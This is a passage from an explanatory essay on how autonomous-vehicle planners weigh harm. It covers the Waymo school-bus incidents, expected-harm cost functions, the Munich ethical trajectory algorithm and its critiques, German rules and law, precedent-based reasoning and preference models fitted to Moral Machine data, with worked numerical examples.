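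The incident of 12 January 2026 is the best documented. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for the bus. Land Line reports that the vehicle then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles, including this one, passed the bus.

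A better order of priority would not have prevented this. A rulebook calculates violations from the facts it receives, so if the signals are recorded as inactive, driving past the bus scores zero on the school-bus rule, and the planner could have driven on even with that rule ranked above every other. A rule about evidence might have helped, for instance that a vehicle whose own cameras show a stop arm must wait until the arm retracts, whatever the assistant says. Such a rule would sometimes leave a vehicle waiting behind a broken-down bus, but that is probably an acceptable drawback.

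The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the January incident and is also investigating another on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. According to the summary of its filing in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had finished updating every affected vehicle. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The query is not a finding against the company, but will assess whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

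## Weighing consequences and the limits placed on it

### Expected harm and the cost function

The rulebook settled the pavement scene only because the planner was assumed to know how the pedestrians would behave. On a real road it has nothing better than probabilities. A consequentialist planner uses them to calculate expected harm. It multiplies the harm of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. For a trajectory *u* with *n* possible outcomes,

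expected harm of *u* = *p*₁(*u*)·*h*₁(*u*) + … + *p*ₙ(*u*)·*h*ₙ(*u*).

The trajectory appears in both factors because it can affect both, as gentle slowing does in the pavement scene.

Vehicles also have to reach their destinations, and passengers dislike sudden braking. A cost function therefore adds terms such as delay and discomfort to the expected harm, and multiplies each term by a weight. The planner selects the trajectory with the lowest total. No term has absolute priority, so enough delay can outweigh a small risk of injury. Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, because a vehicle that accepted no risk would never move through a crowd, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

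### Estimating probability and injury

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes step by step how a planner can obtain these numbers. The paper, from the Technical University of Munich, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

A neural network predicts the most likely path of each nearby road user and puts a two-dimensional bell curve around it to represent how far the road user might stray. The planner combines this curve with the outlines of the vehicle and the other road user to calculate the probability of a collision at each moment. Geisslinger and colleagues include only prediction errors in this calculation, leaving out errors in locating road users and in steering the vehicle as planned.

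Their estimate of harm starts from the sudden change of speed that each party undergoes. If A and B have masses *m*_A and *m*_B and speeds *v*_A and *v*_B, and collide at an angle α, then A's speed changes by

Δ*v*_A = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) · √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2·*v*_A·*v*_B·cos α).

When a 1,500 kg car travelling at 15 m/s hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by 14.3 m/s and the car's by 0.7 m/s. A second formula turns the change of speed into a harm value between 0 and 1:

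*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁·Δ*v* − *c*_area)).

The curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at low speeds and then steep. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted its coefficients to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The last coefficient reflects which part of the vehicle takes the impact. *H* corresponds to the probability of a serious injury (level 3 on the six-level scale trauma researchers use) or worse.

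Some features of this model are moral choices. Above the threshold for a serious injury, death counts no more than a broken thigh bone, because Geisslinger and colleagues did not want to decide in general whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. They also exclude age, although the same impact injures a frail person more severely than a fit one. Including age would make the estimate more accurate, but the planner would then treat people differently because of their age.

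### The pavement scene as a weighted sum

Wongpiromsarn's collision score, the square of the impact speed, is proportional to the vehicle's kinetic energy. If the vehicle holds its speed, it hits somebody at 15 m/s with a probability of 0.001, so the expected score is 225 × 0.001 = 0.225. Slowing gently gives 175 × 0.010 = 1.75, almost eight times as much, because it makes a pedestrian ten times as likely to enter the road and reduces the impact speed by less than 2 m/s. Braking hard and moving out of the lane both score 0.

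Wongpiromsarn ranks collision avoidance, lane keeping, traffic flow and comfort, but a planner could also add up the same measurements as a weighted sum. The table shows these sums for three invented sets of weights, each listed in the same order as the measurements.

| Trajectory | Cost with weights 1, 1, 0.01, 0.01 | Cost with weights 10, 1, 0.01, 0.01 | Cost with weights 10, 0.1, 0.01, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
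| Hold speed in lane | **0.225** | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Slow at 1 m/s² | 1.77 | 17.52 | 17.52 |
| Brake at 4.5 m/s² | 0.273 | **0.273** | 0.273 |
| Hold speed, move 1 m out of lane | 1 | 1 | **0.1** |

The vehicle holds its speed with the weights in the first column. Multiplying the collision weight by ten makes it brake, and also dividing the lane weight by ten makes it move out of its lane. No set of positive weights makes it slow gently, because slowing gently is worse than holding speed on both collision and flow and no better on the other criteria.

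The result in the first column is close. Holding speed scores 0.225 and the emergency stop 0.273, where lower is better, so the vehicle would brake if the probability that somebody steps out were 0.0013 instead of 0.001. The forecast of how pedestrians react matters just as much. If they ignored the vehicle's speed, gentle slowing would score 175 × 0.001 plus a little for the delay, about 0.193, which would be the lowest of the options. If the brakes act half a second late, the expected squared speed for the emergency stop rises from 0 to 67.5 × 0.02 = 1.35, six times the figure for holding speed.

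A weighted sum avoids the odd result that strict ranking gave for a one-centimetre drift out of the lane, because the drift adds at most 0.01 to the sum.

### What could justify a weight

Weights set how much one outcome counts against another, and they are easier to judge when converted into numbers of events. In all three columns, a needless emergency stop carries a penalty of 0.2725. With a collision weight of 1, a certain collision at 15 m/s carries a penalty of 225, equal to about 830 needless stops, and with a weight of 10 it equals about 8,300.

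One way to test such a rate is to compare it with the value governments place on preventing a death when they decide whether to fund a safer junction. Suppose that one collision in ten at this speed kills the pedestrian, and that preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly the British figure. Ignoring injuries, each collision then costs £200,000. At 830 needless stops per collision, the implied cost of each stop is about £240, far more than most passengers would pay to avoid a jolt. At 8,300 stops, it falls to £24. On these assumptions, the collision weight of 10 is easier to defend than the weight of 1, although the cost function leaves out the risk that a hard stop causes a rear-end crash.

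Designers could instead infer weights from how people drive. Most drivers would hold their speed past the pedestrians, which fits the first set. But a common habit may still be careless, and Wongpiromsarn cites preference data showing that people disagree about the best way to drive. Geisslinger and colleagues want road users to settle such parameters by social consensus and propose user studies as the next step, but they do not explain how to combine conflicting answers.

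The lane weight raises a different problem. To a consequentialist, crossing a painted line matters only because somebody may be coming the other way, and the four scenarios contain no oncoming traffic. If the planner can see that the opposite lane is empty, a weight of 0.1 or even less is reasonable. If a bend hides the road ahead, no fixed weight is reliable, and the planner should estimate the probability of a head-on crash and count it as expected harm. Designers can more easily defend a weight on harm itself than one on a stand-in such as lane crossing.

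### Making a sum sensitive to distribution

Total expected harm does not depend on who bears it. Suppose one trajectory gives a cyclist a risk of 0.004 and everybody else none, while another gives each of four people a risk of 0.0012. The totals are 0.004 and 0.0048, so a planner that minimises the total puts all the risk on the cyclist.

Squaring each person's risk before adding the risks together reverses the choice. The cyclist's trajectory then scores 0.000016 and the shared one about 0.000006, because squaring makes large individual risks count disproportionately. The fairer trajectory carries a fifth more risk in total, and the designer has to decide whether the fairness justifies the extra risk. A designer can also penalise differences between people, penalise the worst harm that anyone might suffer, or cap the risk a trajectory may carry. The Munich algorithm uses the last three methods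 along with a discount for people responsible for the danger.

Before weighing consequences, the planner sorts its candidate trajectories into four levels: valid, above the maximum acceptable risk, heading for a collision, and physically impossible. It then chooses only from the highest level that contains any trajectory. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the maximum risk, the vehicle stays behind them as long as staying behind is valid. Among valid trajectories, the planner minimises the sum of penalties for risk, progress and comfort. When none is valid, it minimises the risk penalty alone. Geisslinger and colleagues do not set the maximum. They suggest the safety level of human drivers as an initial indication, but expect the public to demand considerably more safety.

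For each road user *i*, the planner takes the highest value of collision probability times harm at any moment along the trajectory, and treats it as that person's risk *R*ᵢ. It does not add up the moments, because they are chances of the same collision. The risk cost then combines four principles:

*J*_risk = *w*_B·*J*_B + *w*_E·*J*_E + *w*_M·*J*_M − *w*_B·*J*_R.

*J*_B is the average risk, the sum of all *R*ᵢ divided by the number of road users. Geisslinger and colleagues call minimising *J*_B the Bayes principle, which amounts to ordinary utilitarian weighing.

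The planner calculates *J*_E, which represents equality, by averaging the difference in risk |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| over every pair of road users. If three people have risks of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.006, the differences are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.005, and *J*_E is about 0.0033.

The term *J*_M applies the maximin principle, which Geisslinger and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Rawls. It is the greatest harm anyone might suffer, however improbable, raised to a power γ of at least 1. Because harm lies between 0 and 1, a higher power shrinks it, which keeps very unlikely disasters from dominating the sum.

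*J*_R is the sum of *r*ᵢ·*R*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ is a person's share of responsibility for the danger, from 0 up to but not including 1. Because *J*_R has a minus sign, the planner gives less weight to the risk faced by people who created the danger. To assign responsibility, the planner works out where each road user could go without breaking a traffic rule. A cyclist who collides with the vehicle outside that area counts as responsible. Drivers always carry a small share because the mass of their vehicles endangers others, and a driver who runs into the vehicle ahead carries more.

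This last principle is the hardest to accept in the pavement scene. A child who runs into the road has left the area that the rules allow, so the planner would discount the child's injury, although nobody holds a small child responsible for running. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing an attacker. Two terms in their preprint's formula can also together reward a higher risk to a responsible person, although they say that the algorithm never gains by raising it. This happens because *J*_B divides by the number of road users and *J*_R does not. With four road users and *r* = 0.5, a pedestrian's risk adds a quarter of its value through *J*_B and subtracts half through *J*_R. Dividing *J*_R by the same number corrects this.

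### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the vehicle's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. All four weights were meant to be equal. The simulated road users followed fixed paths whatever the vehicle did, so the team left the responsibility principle out of the test.

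Most risks were close to zero under every planner, so the comparison uses the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed the vehicle to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, and exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to clearly lower risks. This good result was likely from the start, because the risk values come from the same model that the planner minimises. The simulated crashes were a more independent check and provide weaker support, since total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The team attributes this similarity to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. When the paper appeared, the team had validated the algorithm only in simulation and planned to try it on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

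In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (February 2026), Leon Tolksdorf and colleagues point out that two road users can face different risks from the same encounter. A vehicle that overtakes through a driver's blind spot may have exact information about where both cars are going, while the driver is unaware of the vehicle. The planner therefore calculates the risk of each encounter twice, once from the vehicle's perspective and once from its estimate of the other person's. An egoistic planner minimises the vehicle's own risk, an altruistic one minimises the others' risk, and a collective one minimises the average of the two.

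Tolksdorf and colleagues tested these planners in 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 at lane merges, and 65 recorded on an American highway. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the risk to the vehicle itself by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The altruistic planner did worst overall, because it put the vehicle at considerable risk without consistently protecting others better than the collective planner. In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated the vehicle into a narrow gap if it estimated that the other drivers could predict its path well, and otherwise slowed down and merged behind them.

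The percentages have different starting points, so they alone do not show how much risk moved from one party to another. They also measure a modelled cost, not injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were, since methods for estimating this are still at an early stage. Their criticism that the Munich algorithm ignores all such asymmetries is slightly overstated. The algorithm uses a single perspective on where everyone is heading, but its formula for the change of speed gives a pedestrian and a car very different harms.

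Other road users did not react to the vehicle in either set of simulations, so neither test could have detected an effect like the one in the pavement scene, where those users' reaction made gentle slowing the worst option.

### The dispute over the principles

Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the Munich algorithm in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), a comment in the journal that had published the algorithm. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, they argue that some of the principles have been taken out of context and may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

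The pavement scene contains such a conflict if the vehicle can only hold its speed or slow gently. Minimising the average risk favours holding speed, by 0.225 to 1.75. Minimising the worst possible harm favours slowing, because an impact at 13.2 m/s is less severe than one at 15 m/s and the likelihood of each impact does not count under this principle.

Giving weight to equality can lead a planner to raise one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose a pedestrian faces a risk of 0.004 on either of two trajectories, while the vehicle's passenger faces 0.001 on the first and 0.004 on the second. If the worst possible harm is the same on both, only the average risk and the difference between the two risks matter. With equal weights, the first trajectory scores 0.0025 + 0.003 = 0.0055 and the second scores 0.004 + 0 = 0.004. The planner selects the second because its score is lower,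 which quadruples the passenger's risk and does not help the pedestrian. This is the basis of what philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality. In traffic, the penalty for delay or the cap on risk may prevent this outcome, but the risk formula does not. A lower weight for equality would help. With two road users, the formula no longer favours levelling down once the equality weight *w*_E is less than half of *w*_B, the weight on average risk.

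The objection about context is strongest against maximin. Rawls proposed the principle for the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's prospects over a whole life, but the Munich planner applies it to the severity of one possible collision in the next few seconds. The person who faces the worst outcome in one planning cycle may be among the best-off people in the city, and the planner has no data on this.

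Geisslinger and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their original paper contains part of one. They argue that no single principle satisfies the requirements of ethical choice and that the weights should express a public compromise. If so, conflict between the principles is to be expected, much like the conflict between speed and comfort in a cost function. This answers the complaint that the principles disagree, but it does not explain why a principle should keep any weight in a case where following it would make one person worse off for no one's benefit.

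### Maximin on its own

The philosopher Derek Leben had already proposed a planner that relies on maximin alone in *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). For each available action, the vehicle estimates every affected person's probability of survival. It then selects the action whose lowest survival probability is highest. Leben justifies the procedure by arguing that self-interested people would agree to it if they did not know which of the affected people they would be. Unlike the maximin term in the Munich algorithm, his version accounts for how likely the harm is.

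Keeling objected in 2018 that Leben's algorithm gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off. In an invented example, ten people are in danger. Under one action, one of them has a 50 per cent chance of survival and the other nine have 99 per cent. Under the alternative, the one has 51 per cent and the nine have 52 per cent. The algorithm selects the alternative because its lowest chance of survival is 51 per cent rather than 50, even though the expected number of deaths rises from 0.59 to 4.81.

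Maximin favours the second action, which raises one person's chance of survival by one percentage point and lowers that of each of the other nine by 47. A defender can answer that each of the nine is still better off than the one, and that nobody should have to accept the worst position for the sake of others' gains. But people who did not know which of the ten they were would have an average survival chance of about 94 per cent under the first action and 52 per cent under the second. It is hard to see why self-interest would lead them to choose the second unless they cared only about the worst case. Keeling's objection seems decisive against maximin as a complete procedure, though not against giving the worst-off some extra weight.

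### The argument against trading lives

Maximin does have one attraction for critics of consequentialism. It compares people one at a time, so small benefits to many people never add up to outweigh a grave loss to one. Many people think that this is how killing works, and would object to a vehicle that killed one person to save five even if its estimates were perfect. Their argument can be set out in steps:

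1. A person who is not in danger has a claim that nobody direct a lethal danger at them.
2. The duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help, so the need to save somebody else does not override that claim.
3. More people in need of help do not change this, because none of them individually has a stronger claim than the person who would die.
4. A planner that minimises total expected harm will direct danger at a safe person whenever this lowers the total.
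5. Designers settle the matter in advance, without the pressure that might excuse a driver.
6. Designers may therefore not let the total alone decide.

The fourth step follows from the arithmetic, but the second applies less widely than it seems to. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a later book by Paulo and Kirchmair and retraces its discussion of Philippa Foot, who distinguished negative duties not to harm from positive duties to help. On her account, the driver of a runaway vehicle faces two negative duties, since the vehicle will kill somebody either way, and may choose the lesser harm. An autonomous vehicle that is about to hit one of two groups is in the same position, so the second step does not apply and the number of people harmed may count.

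The argument is strongest where the vehicle would have to use somebody to stop the danger. Paulo and Kirchmair imagine an empty car whose brakes have failed, heading for five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to steer a small occupied vehicle into its path, which kills the passenger. They conclude that a car may turn away from a larger group towards a smaller one, but may not sacrifice the passenger in this way. Hölzer points out that philosophers have found no widely accepted explanation for this distinction, and that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who had defended diverting the danger, later gave up that view. He would make braking, rather than evasive action, the default in a crash.

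That proposal also bears on the first step, which presupposes that some people are safe until the vehicle acts. In *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021), Geisslinger and other colleagues observe that a planner, unlike a trolley, has no initial setting, because it actively computes every trajectory, including straight ahead. If no trajectory is the default, the presupposition is false. A rule that the vehicle brakes in its lane would restore a default that road users could rely on. The rule should probably allow the vehicle to steer into clearly empty space, since this directs danger at no one.

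The argument's most serious difficulty is risk. Every trip puts people on the pavement in some danger for the benefit of those in the vehicle, so the first step would forbid driving if it covered every small risk of death. If it covers only certain or highly probable death, the argument needs a probability threshold somewhere between 0.001 and 1, and none of its steps gives one.

A consequentialist can also argue that, before anyone knows who will be standing where, a fleet that minimises casualties may reduce everyone's chance of being killed, including that of the people it eventually hits. This argument works only if the reduction reaches everyone. People who walk everywhere and never ride in such vehicles might bear more of the risk and receive less of the benefit, and fewer casualties overall would not compensate them.

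### The German rules and the German law

Germany has specified which of these comparisons a vehicle may make. An ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules in June 2017. In July 2021, the legislature added binding requirements to the Road Traffic Act for driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Section 1e requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm.

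| Comparison | Ethics commission, 2017 | Road Traffic Act, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| People against animals or property | Required: the vehicle must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people | Required: the system must consider the importance of what is at stake, with human life first |
| People by age, sex, or physical or mental condition | Forbidden | Forbidden: no weighting by personal characteristics when human lives are at risk either way |
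| One victim's life against the lives of others | Forbidden | No express rule |
| Fewer injured people against more, as a general aim of programming | May be justifiable | No express rule on numbers, but the system must reduce harm |
| People who take part in creating the traffic risk against uninvolved people | The former may not sacrifice the latter | No express rule |

The commission reconciles its ban on offsetting victims with its tolerance for programming that reduces injuries by distinguishing an identified victim from a risk that everyone shares. It argues that if the programming lowers every road user's risk to the same degree, it was also in the interest of the people it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everybody although a few unknown people will suffer side effects. It did not reach full agreement on cases in which several people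 are already in immediate danger and the vehicle can only save more or fewer of them. It also held that programmers cannot standardise a genuine choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical doubt.

The ban on offsetting has a constitutional background. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have treated the innocent people on board as mere objects to save others. The 2021 act has no equally explicit rule about numbers. The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic of any of them, so the wording does not rule out a planner that compares how many people each option would harm, although a court might read the constitutional principle into the act.

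The Munich harm model complies with the ban on using personal characteristics, since it uses masses, speeds and angles and distinguishes people only by whether a vehicle protects them. Its discount for responsible road users depends on conduct rather than age or sex, so the ban does not obviously cover it. Applying the discount to a child would be harder to defend, because the planner would have to either ignore the child's age or consider a characteristic that it may not use to weigh lives.

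Both German texts deal mainly with situations where some harm is unavoidable. In the pavement scene nobody is in the road yet, and the manufacturer cannot work out from the priority for human life whether a risk of one in a thousand justifies an emergency stop. Neither text sets a maximum acceptable risk for ordinary driving or specifies how much weight to give a possible injury against a delay that is certain.

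## Reasoning from past cases

Casuistry settles a doubtful case by comparing it with cases whose verdict is already clear, without first ranking every rule or assigning a value to every outcome. It builds on judgements about particular cases. People may be sure that a particular vehicle was right to slow down on a particular road, even if they cannot say how much a possible injury should weigh against a delay that is certain. Catholic confessors developed the method most fully in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Common-law judges do something similar when they follow earlier decisions, and most of the precise theory of case-based reasoning comes from attempts to model how they do it.

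In computing, reasoning from past cases is called case-based reasoning, and it has five steps. The planner describes the situation by its morally relevant features, retrieves stored cases that share some of them, and compares those cases with the present one. It then adapts the earlier decision to the differences. If a precedent approves a gap of 1.5 metres beside a cyclist at 30 km/h, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h might leave 2 metres. Finally, a person has to judge the new decision and store it with the verdict, because a planner that stored all its own decisions as good would turn its mistakes into precedents.

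### When a precedent binds

Comparison is the hardest step to define, since any two situations are alike in some respects and different in others. John Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon proposed an exact test in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (2012). On their account, a court must decide consistently with how earlier courts weighed the reasons on each side. A court decides for the plaintiff or the defendant, but the definitions fit any choice between two options, such as moving out of the lane or staying in it.

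- A factor is a feature of the situation that counts for one of the options. A situation *X* is a set of factors, usually with some on each side.
- A reason is a set of factors that all count for the same option.
- A precedent consists of a situation *X*, the option judged right in it, and the reason *U* that justified this verdict. *U* contains factors from *X* that support the verdict, though not necessarily all of them.

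Each precedent ranks some reasons above others. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases*, defines the ranking for any reason *V* against the verdict and any reason *W* in its favour:

*V* < *W* if and only if *V* ⊆ *X* and *U* ⊆ *W*.

The reason behind the verdict, *U*, therefore outranks every opposing reason present in the situation, and so does any reason that contains *U* and something more. The precedent does not rank opposing factors that were absent.

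A set of precedents is consistent if it never ranks one reason both above and below another. To test a possible decision, the planner adds it to the set as if it were a precedent and checks whether the set remains consistent. If only one option passes, the precedents bind the planner to it, and if both pass, the planner may choose either. A court distinguishes a precedent when it declines to follow it because the new case is relevantly different. The test allows the planner to do the same if the new case contains an opposing factor that the old one did not, or lacks part of the reason *U*, unless another precedent rules it out.

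Horty also described a simpler version, the result model, which ignores the stated reason for a decision. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that, under this model, a new case must be decided the same way as a precedent if it has all the factors that supported the old verdict and no additional ones against it.

### The pavement scene decided by precedent

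Suppose a review panel has judged two earlier incidents, both invented for this example. In each, people stood near the kerb on a road with a solid centre line, and the vehicle moved out of its lane to give them room.

| | Invented precedent A | Invented precedent B |
|---|---|---|
| Factors for moving out | People near the kerb, oncoming lane empty | People near the kerb |
| Factors for staying in lane | Solid line | Solid line, oncoming car near |
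| Panel's verdict on moving out | Right | Wrong |
| Panel's reason | People near the kerb and oncoming lane empty | Oncoming car near |

The verdict in B counts as a decision for staying in the lane. The next table shows how both precedents apply to four new situations, each with a solid line and people near the kerb.

| New situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Oncoming lane empty, a child among the people | Bound to move out |
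| Oncoming car near, road wet | Bound to stay in lane |
| Oncoming lane empty, road wet | Free |
| Bend hides the oncoming lane | Free, as neither precedent applies |

In the first situation, the solid line is the only reason to stay. A decision to stay would therefore rank the solid line above the people and the empty lane together, the reverse of the ranking in A. The child is a further reason to move out, so the argument for moving out is stronger than in A. In the second situation, a decision to move out would contradict B, and the wet road is a further reason to stay.

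If the lane is empty and the road is wet, the planner can distinguish A, because the wet road is a factor for staying that the panel has never weighed. But the planner must rely on that factor, since staying because of the solid line alone would still contradict A. If the panel later approves a decision to stay and gives the wet road as its reason, it creates a precedent that binds other vehicles in the same conditions, even where the centre line is broken.

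In the hidden-bend case, the outcome depends on which reason the panel gave for its verdict in A. If the panel had cited only the people near the kerb, that reason would outweigh a solid line in every later case, and the precedents would require a vehicle to cross a solid line on a blind bend. The result model avoids this because a precedent binds only when the new case has all the factors that supported the old verdict, including the empty lane.

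The example also oversimplifies the effect of a wet road, which makes a sideways movement riskier but lengthens the braking distance too. If the brakes manage only 3 m/s² instead of 4.5, a vehicle making an emergency stop from 15 m/s is still travelling at about 8.7 m/s when it reaches the pedestrians, which favours moving sideways. In the model, each factor can favour only one side, so the designers would have to replace "wet road" with two factors, one for steering and one for braking.

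On a dry road with a solid line and an empty oncoming lane, precedent A requires the vehicle to move out of its lane. The ranked rules and the weighted sum did so only under particular assumptions about the pedestrians, the brakes or the weights. The precedent gives the same result whether the probability that somebody steps out is one in a thousand or one in ten, unless the panel recognises a factor such as "somebody is looking at a phone". Three of the four trajectories stay in the lane, but precedents A and B don't cover speed, so they provide no basis for choosing between an emergency stop and holding speed.

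When precedents leave a planner free to choose, it still needs a way to decide. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) describes a rival model with a default outcome that applies when a case has no factors. A past case overrides the default if the new case contains all its factors, and a more detailed past case can override a less detailed one. If the default is to stay in lane, the vehicle does so on the blind bend. On the wet road, however, it moves out, because this model does not record which side a factor favours and treats the wet road as irrelevant until a stored case mentions it. The default needs to be chosen carefully, because even one that sounds safe, such as "slow down a little when in doubt", can be the worst choice, as slowing gently was in the pavement scene.

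### When precedents conflict

Panels that work separately will eventually contradict one another. Suppose that a second panel, unaware of A, approves a vehicle's decision to stay in its lane when the road was wet, people were near the kerb and the oncoming lane was empty. The panel gives the solid line as its reason, not the wet road. This precedent, C, ranks the solid line above the people and the empty lane, so it contradicts A.

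The original test fails here, since no decision can make an inconsistent set consistent. Canavotto develops a revision suggested by Horty, which requires only that a new decision add no further inconsistency. In another case like A, the planner may then either stay or move out, because each option contradicts one panel but has the support of the other. If one of the people is a child, the planner must move out, because C no longer supports staying. The second panel did not weigh the solid line in C against a child.

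Canavotto proves that this test always leaves at least one permissible decision. A planner with contradictory precedents therefore never gets stuck the way one with conflicting hard constraints does. The test also takes little computation. Ten factors on each side give more than a million pairs of opposing reasons, but her shortcut needs at most 2,000 comparisons for a thousand precedents. Where both options are permissible and each contradicts some precedent, she suggests preferring the one that contradicts fewer precedents and has at least as many in support. That works if the panels judge independently, but a company that filed the same kind of incident a hundred times could outweigh everybody else.

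Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit want machines to acquire norms in this way. In *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023), Canavotto presents the approach as a hybrid modelled on the common law. Her summary in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) explains that many people can build up the norms piece by piece as circumstances arise. She gives a robot childminder as a possible application. A vehicle would also need perception software that reliably detects each factor, because if the software fails to detect an oncoming car, the planner will retrieve A instead of B.

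### Programs that retrieve moral cases

The term "case-based" also covers systems that work quite differently from this model. The early ones retrieved and compared cases but left the decision to a human. Bruce McLaren developed two of them at the University of Pittsburgh.

In the 1990s, Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley built Truth-Teller, a program that compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell somebody the truth. It matched the reasons for and against disclosure in the two cases and wrote a short text about the important similarities and differences. Five professional ethicists graded these texts at a little over 6 out of 10 on average, and gave comparisons written by two graduate students about 8.

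The next program, SIROCCO, dealt with engineering ethics. Its cases came from the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, which had published its reasoning for decades. A user entered the facts as a sequence of events in a restricted vocabulary. The program found roughly similar cases with a quick match, compared their sequences with the new one in detail, and then listed earlier cases and sections of the professional code that might apply. It was better than text-search programs at finding the material the board had cited.

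Neither program gave a verdict, and McLaren thought people should draw their own conclusions. An engineer can spend an afternoon reading the retrieved cases, but a vehicle two seconds from the pedestrians has to complete the comparison itself. Horty's model is therefore more useful here than these programs, although no one has used it to drive a car.

### Principles induced from cases

A second group of systems uses cases only to find a principle. The website Machine Ethics describes the procedure in four steps: establish cases on which people agree, identify their ethically relevant features and the corresponding duties, derive a principle that balances the duties when they conflict, and install that principle in the machine.

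GenEth, by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, follows this pattern. An ethicist scores two possible actions on each duty and says which one is right. The program subtracts one set of scores from the other and searches for minimum differences that include every case with one verdict and none with the other. This technique, inductive logic programming, produces a rule that people can read. In the Andersons' medical example, as Hooker and Kim report it, the program produced the rule that a healthcare worker should challenge a patient's decision only if the decision is not fully autonomous and the patient faces either some harm or the loss of a large benefit.

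GenEth's driving example is about when a car should take control from its human driver. The car's duties include preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. In one case, the driver is speeding to a hospital with a passenger, and the car should not interfere. In others, the car should take over because the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason, or is about to hit somebody and has not started to brake. To test the principles from this and other domains, the Andersons put 28 questions to five ethicists, who agreed with GenEth in 123 of their 140 answers.

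*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) proposes using the same technique to fill gaps in engineers' hand-written rules, because many morally relevant decisions "cannot be foreseen in advance in their full detail". A different method uses judged cases to estimate how strongly each reason counts. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024) reports an accuracy of at least 95 per cent under reasonable conditions, and at least 80 per cent when the training cases make up only a small share of all possible ones. Noisy or even inconsistent training data reduced accuracy only a little. These figures are encouraging for a fleet with few judged cases, but they do not measure whether the verdicts were right.

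Once such a system has its principle or weights, it no longer needs the cases. A planner that uses GenEth's rule is following a rule, and one that adds up estimated weights works much like a planner with a cost function. The difference matters in practice when a situation has a new feature. Under Horty's model, a planner can distinguish a precedent because the road is wet, while an induced rule that does not mention wet roads produces the same decision whether the road is wet or dry.

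### Preferences fitted to votes

The Moral Machine, an online game in which visitors decided whom an autonomous vehicle with failed brakes should kill, is the largest collection of judged traffic cases. It gathered about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. The cases varied the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the people, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether any of the potential victims were pets.

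In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues turned part of this data into a decision procedure. They used 18 million choices by 1.3 million participants to fit a model of each participant's preferences, then averaged the models into one. The system uses the averaged model to select the outcome that participants would probably have voted for in a new dilemma, so they don't have to vote on each one. In the researchers' tests, the averaged model almost always gave the same outcome as a vote among the individual models.

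Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, wanted to find out which considerations best predict the choices. They took 12.5 million decisions in which an empty vehicle had to hit the pedestrians on one side of the road or the other. In their main model, the value of saving one side is

*v* = Σ *u*ᵢ·*l*ᵢ + Σ *λ*ₘ·*f*ₘ.

Here *l*ᵢ is 1 if character *i* is on that side and 0 otherwise, and *u*ᵢ is the value that participants place on that character. The second sum adds moral principles, such as a penalty if the vehicle must swerve to save that side. If *f*ₘ is 1, principle *m* applies, and *λ*ₘ is its importance. The probability that a participant saves the left side is then

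*P*(left) = e^(*v*_left) / (e^(*v*_left) + e^(*v*_right)).

For example, if the left side is worth 1 more than the right, the predicted probability is 73 per cent. The team trained several versions on four fifths of the decisions and tested them on the rest.

| Version | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Every character counts equally | 57.1% |
| All humans count equally, all animals count equally | 63.0% |
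| Each type of character has its own value | 73.2% |
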